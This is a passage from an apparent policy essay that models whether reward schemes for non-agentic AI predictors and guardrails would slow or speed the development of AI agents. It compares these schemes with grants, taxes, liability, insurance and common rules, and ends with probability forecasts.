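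A better predictor might also help agents directly. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that pretraining loss measures a model before reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, which teaches it skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Developers can thus get a much more capable system from a predictor of the same quality, and a better predictor gives them a better starting point.

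Agent developers might have no use for some of LawZero's methods, such as relabelling the training data. Others, such as better ways to estimate whether a plan will succeed, could be very useful to them.

Suppose a reward brings in $100 million of predictor research, of which $30 million comes from teams that would otherwise have worked on agents. If agent developers can use half the results, they gain the equivalent of $50 million of research and lose $30 million, so the reward speeds up agent development. It slows agent development only if the share of predictor research diverted from agent work is larger than the share of results that agent developers can use.

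A funder could forbid winners from licensing their predictors for use in agents, but it couldn't stop rivals from using what they learn from published methods to build agents. Knowledge spillovers are a good reason for the public to pay for early research, but this risk is a reason for caution.

### Safer agents and more agents

The case for guardrails starts from the premise that companies will use agents anyway. If an independent predictor blocks some of the agents' harmful actions, the public is safer even if the predictor replaces none of them. In the energy model, a guardrail is more like a filter on a coal plant's chimney than like renewable power.

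A filter can also lead people to burn more coal, and a guardrail that customers trusted would make agents easier to sell. If a guardrail blocks a fraction *b* of the harm, total harm still falls as long as it doesn't cause the use of agents to grow by more than a factor of

1 / (1 − *b*).

A guardrail that blocks half the harm from each use of an agent reduces total harm unless it more than doubles the use of agents. If it blocks 90 percent, use would have to grow more than tenfold for total harm to rise. Only growth that the guardrail causes should count, so the case for good guardrails against ordinary accidents is strong.

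The case for guardrails is weaker for catastrophes. Customers will judge a guardrail by the common failures they can see, such as deleted files and wrong payments. Suppose a guardrail blocks 90 percent of those but only 20 percent of the rare actions that could lead to a catastrophe. If it increases the use of agents by more than 25 percent, it raises the risk of catastrophe. A funder that cares mainly about catastrophes should therefore test separately how well guardrails block those rare actions, and be wary of using sales as its main measure of success.

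### When helping the safer developer backfires

Funders can reduce safety if they try to avoid these problems by backing a developer that is more careful than its rivals, according to *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023).

In their model, developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning the race equals its share of everyone's total performance. If there is a disaster, nobody gets the prize and every developer pays a cost. The odds that a developer avoids causing one are

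*A* × (safety computing)^α × (performance)^(−θ).

Here *A* is how productive safety work is, α is how quickly safety improves with more computing, and θ is how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. Performance grows in proportion to computing raised to the power β.

Suppose that α and β are both 0.5 and that a developer has a 90 percent chance of avoiding a disaster. Cheaper computing lets it double its spending on both safety and performance. If θ is 0.5, its chance of avoiding a disaster rises to about 91.5 percent. If θ is 1.5, that chance falls to about 88 percent, because the more powerful system is harder to make safe. According to the paper, θ can be low when customers buy only safe products, as with self-driving cars.

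Helping one developer also changes what its rivals do. In the model, subsidising a careful developer can lead its rival to take less care in order to keep up, which can make a disaster more likely overall. As an invented example, suppose the careful developer has a 98 percent chance of avoiding a disaster and its rival has a 90 percent chance, so the chance that neither causes one is about 88 percent. If a subsidy raises the careful developer's chance to 99 percent but the rival's falls to 85 percent, the overall chance drops to about 84 percent. When the careful developer expects to lose more from a disaster than its rival does, subsidising the rival is often the better choice.

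A very large subsidy has the opposite effect. If one developer gets so far ahead that the others can hardly compete, it can stop racing and spend heavily on safety. Jensen and colleagues also find that it is better to help a developer that takes safety far more seriously than its rivals, as long as only the winner can cause a disaster. They tested these claims numerically at many settings but did not prove them. They also assume that a better system doesn't win a bigger prize, which favours the result for very large subsidies.

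Their subsidy makes computing cheaper, whereas a pull incentive pays for a result. But if an agent company won a prize for a predictor and spent the money on its next agent, the prize would have much the same effect as the subsidy. A nonprofit that stays out of the race is different, and the authors say a developer who cared only about safety would not face the same problem. LawZero is therefore a better candidate for support than a slightly more careful agent company, even if the company has the better predictor.

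### Comparison with other policies

| Policy | Effect on agents | What the government has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Pull incentive | Competes with them for chips and staff | Whether a system meets the specification |
| Grant | Competes with them for chips and staff | Which team to back |
| Liability and insurance | Makes causing harm more expensive | Who caused the harm, and how much cover to require |
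| Tax on risky systems | Raises their price | How much risk each kind of system creates |
| Common rule | Limits every developer at once | What to limit, and whether developers comply |

Grants suit early research on non-agentic AI better than pull incentives do. But they are no better at slowing the development of agents, and their results can leak in the same way.

**A tax acts on agents directly.** In the freight example, the agent is worth $400,000 a year more to the company than the explaining system. If the agent does $450,000 of harm a year to outsiders, a tax of that amount would lead the company to buy the explaining system. To get the same result with a subsidy, a government would have to pay the company more than $400,000 a year, so a $10 billion fund would cover fewer than 2,500 such companies for ten years. If the harm were only $50,000 a year, the company would pay a tax equal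 to the harm and keep its agent, as it should.

Nobody knows how much harm unsafe AI development will cause, so a tax on it could be set too high and block useful products. Jensen and colleagues describe earlier work by Han and colleagues in which taxes on unsafe development and subsidies for safe development can both reduce risk, but only taxes can slow innovation too much. A country might also keep its tax low so that its companies can compete abroad.

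Liability doesn't require anyone to estimate harm in advance, but it works poorly when the damage exceeds what a company can pay. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, suggests requiring the leading developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a specialised insurer that they own jointly. The insurer could audit its members, pay for safety research and charge riskier members more. If it charged $50 million a year to cover an agent and $5 million to cover a predictor, a developer would save $45 million a year by choosing the predictor, even without a prize. This works only if the insurer can tell agents from predictors, and Trout acknowledges that insurers have sometimes underpriced risks to win customers. Trout works for an AI insurance company, although it did not fund the research.

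In the models, common rules slow a race the most. Gan finds that making every lab devote 25 percent of its computing to safety lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75 percent to about 54 percent if the labs keep racing, compared with about 4 percent if they coordinate their pace. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed, and it does not slow the race in Gan's model.

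A rule shared by all companies could favour agents if it limited only pretraining loss. Pachocki proposes that companies agree on limits based on pretraining loss and other measures, and cross each limit only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. A limit on loss alone would restrict a goal-free predictor as much as an agent's base model. According to Lorica, Anthropic warns that it would also give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning. A rule meant to help non-agentic AI would therefore have to cover reinforcement learning too.

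A pull incentive on its own is therefore a weak way to move investment away from agents. It could be more useful alongside a tax, an insurance requirement or a common rule, because companies would then have more reason to want the product it helped to create.

### Predictions

The probabilities below are judgments based on the record of earlier schemes, not results of the calculation. The first two forecasts don't depend on anyone launching a reward.

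1. By 31 December 2028, no government or foundation will have set aside $1 billion or more for a reward that only non-agentic AI can win (95 percent). Public support for Scientist AI will still come mainly from grants.

2. In 2029, companies that sell agents, or the general-purpose models that run them, will receive more than 90 percent of private investment in general-purpose AI (95 percent). Even if a funder launches a $10 billion reward by the end of 2027, the figure will stay above 90 percent (90 percent).

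The other forecasts apply if someone launches a reward of at least $1 billion for predictors or guardrails by the end of 2028.

3. At least ten teams will enter within 18 months, and more than half of them will adapt a model that already existed at the launch (85 percent). A list of entrants and the models they started from would settle this.

4. At least three quarters of the money paid in the first three years will go to systems that had a working prototype before the launch (80 percent). If most of it goes to predictors that developers designed and trained from scratch after the launch, pull incentives are better at starting early AI research than their record in medicine suggests.

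5. If the target is "safe" or "aligned" AI with no published test, the funder will not have paid the full main prize five years after the launch (80 percent). If the target is a guardrail that must catch planted harmful actions with few false alarms, the funder will have paid at least one team within three years (75 percent).

6. Within two years of the first payment, at least one leading AI company will sell an agent that uses a winning predictor or guardrail (85 percent). To learn whether the scheme had fed agents, an evaluator would then need to find out how many customers bought the agent because of it.
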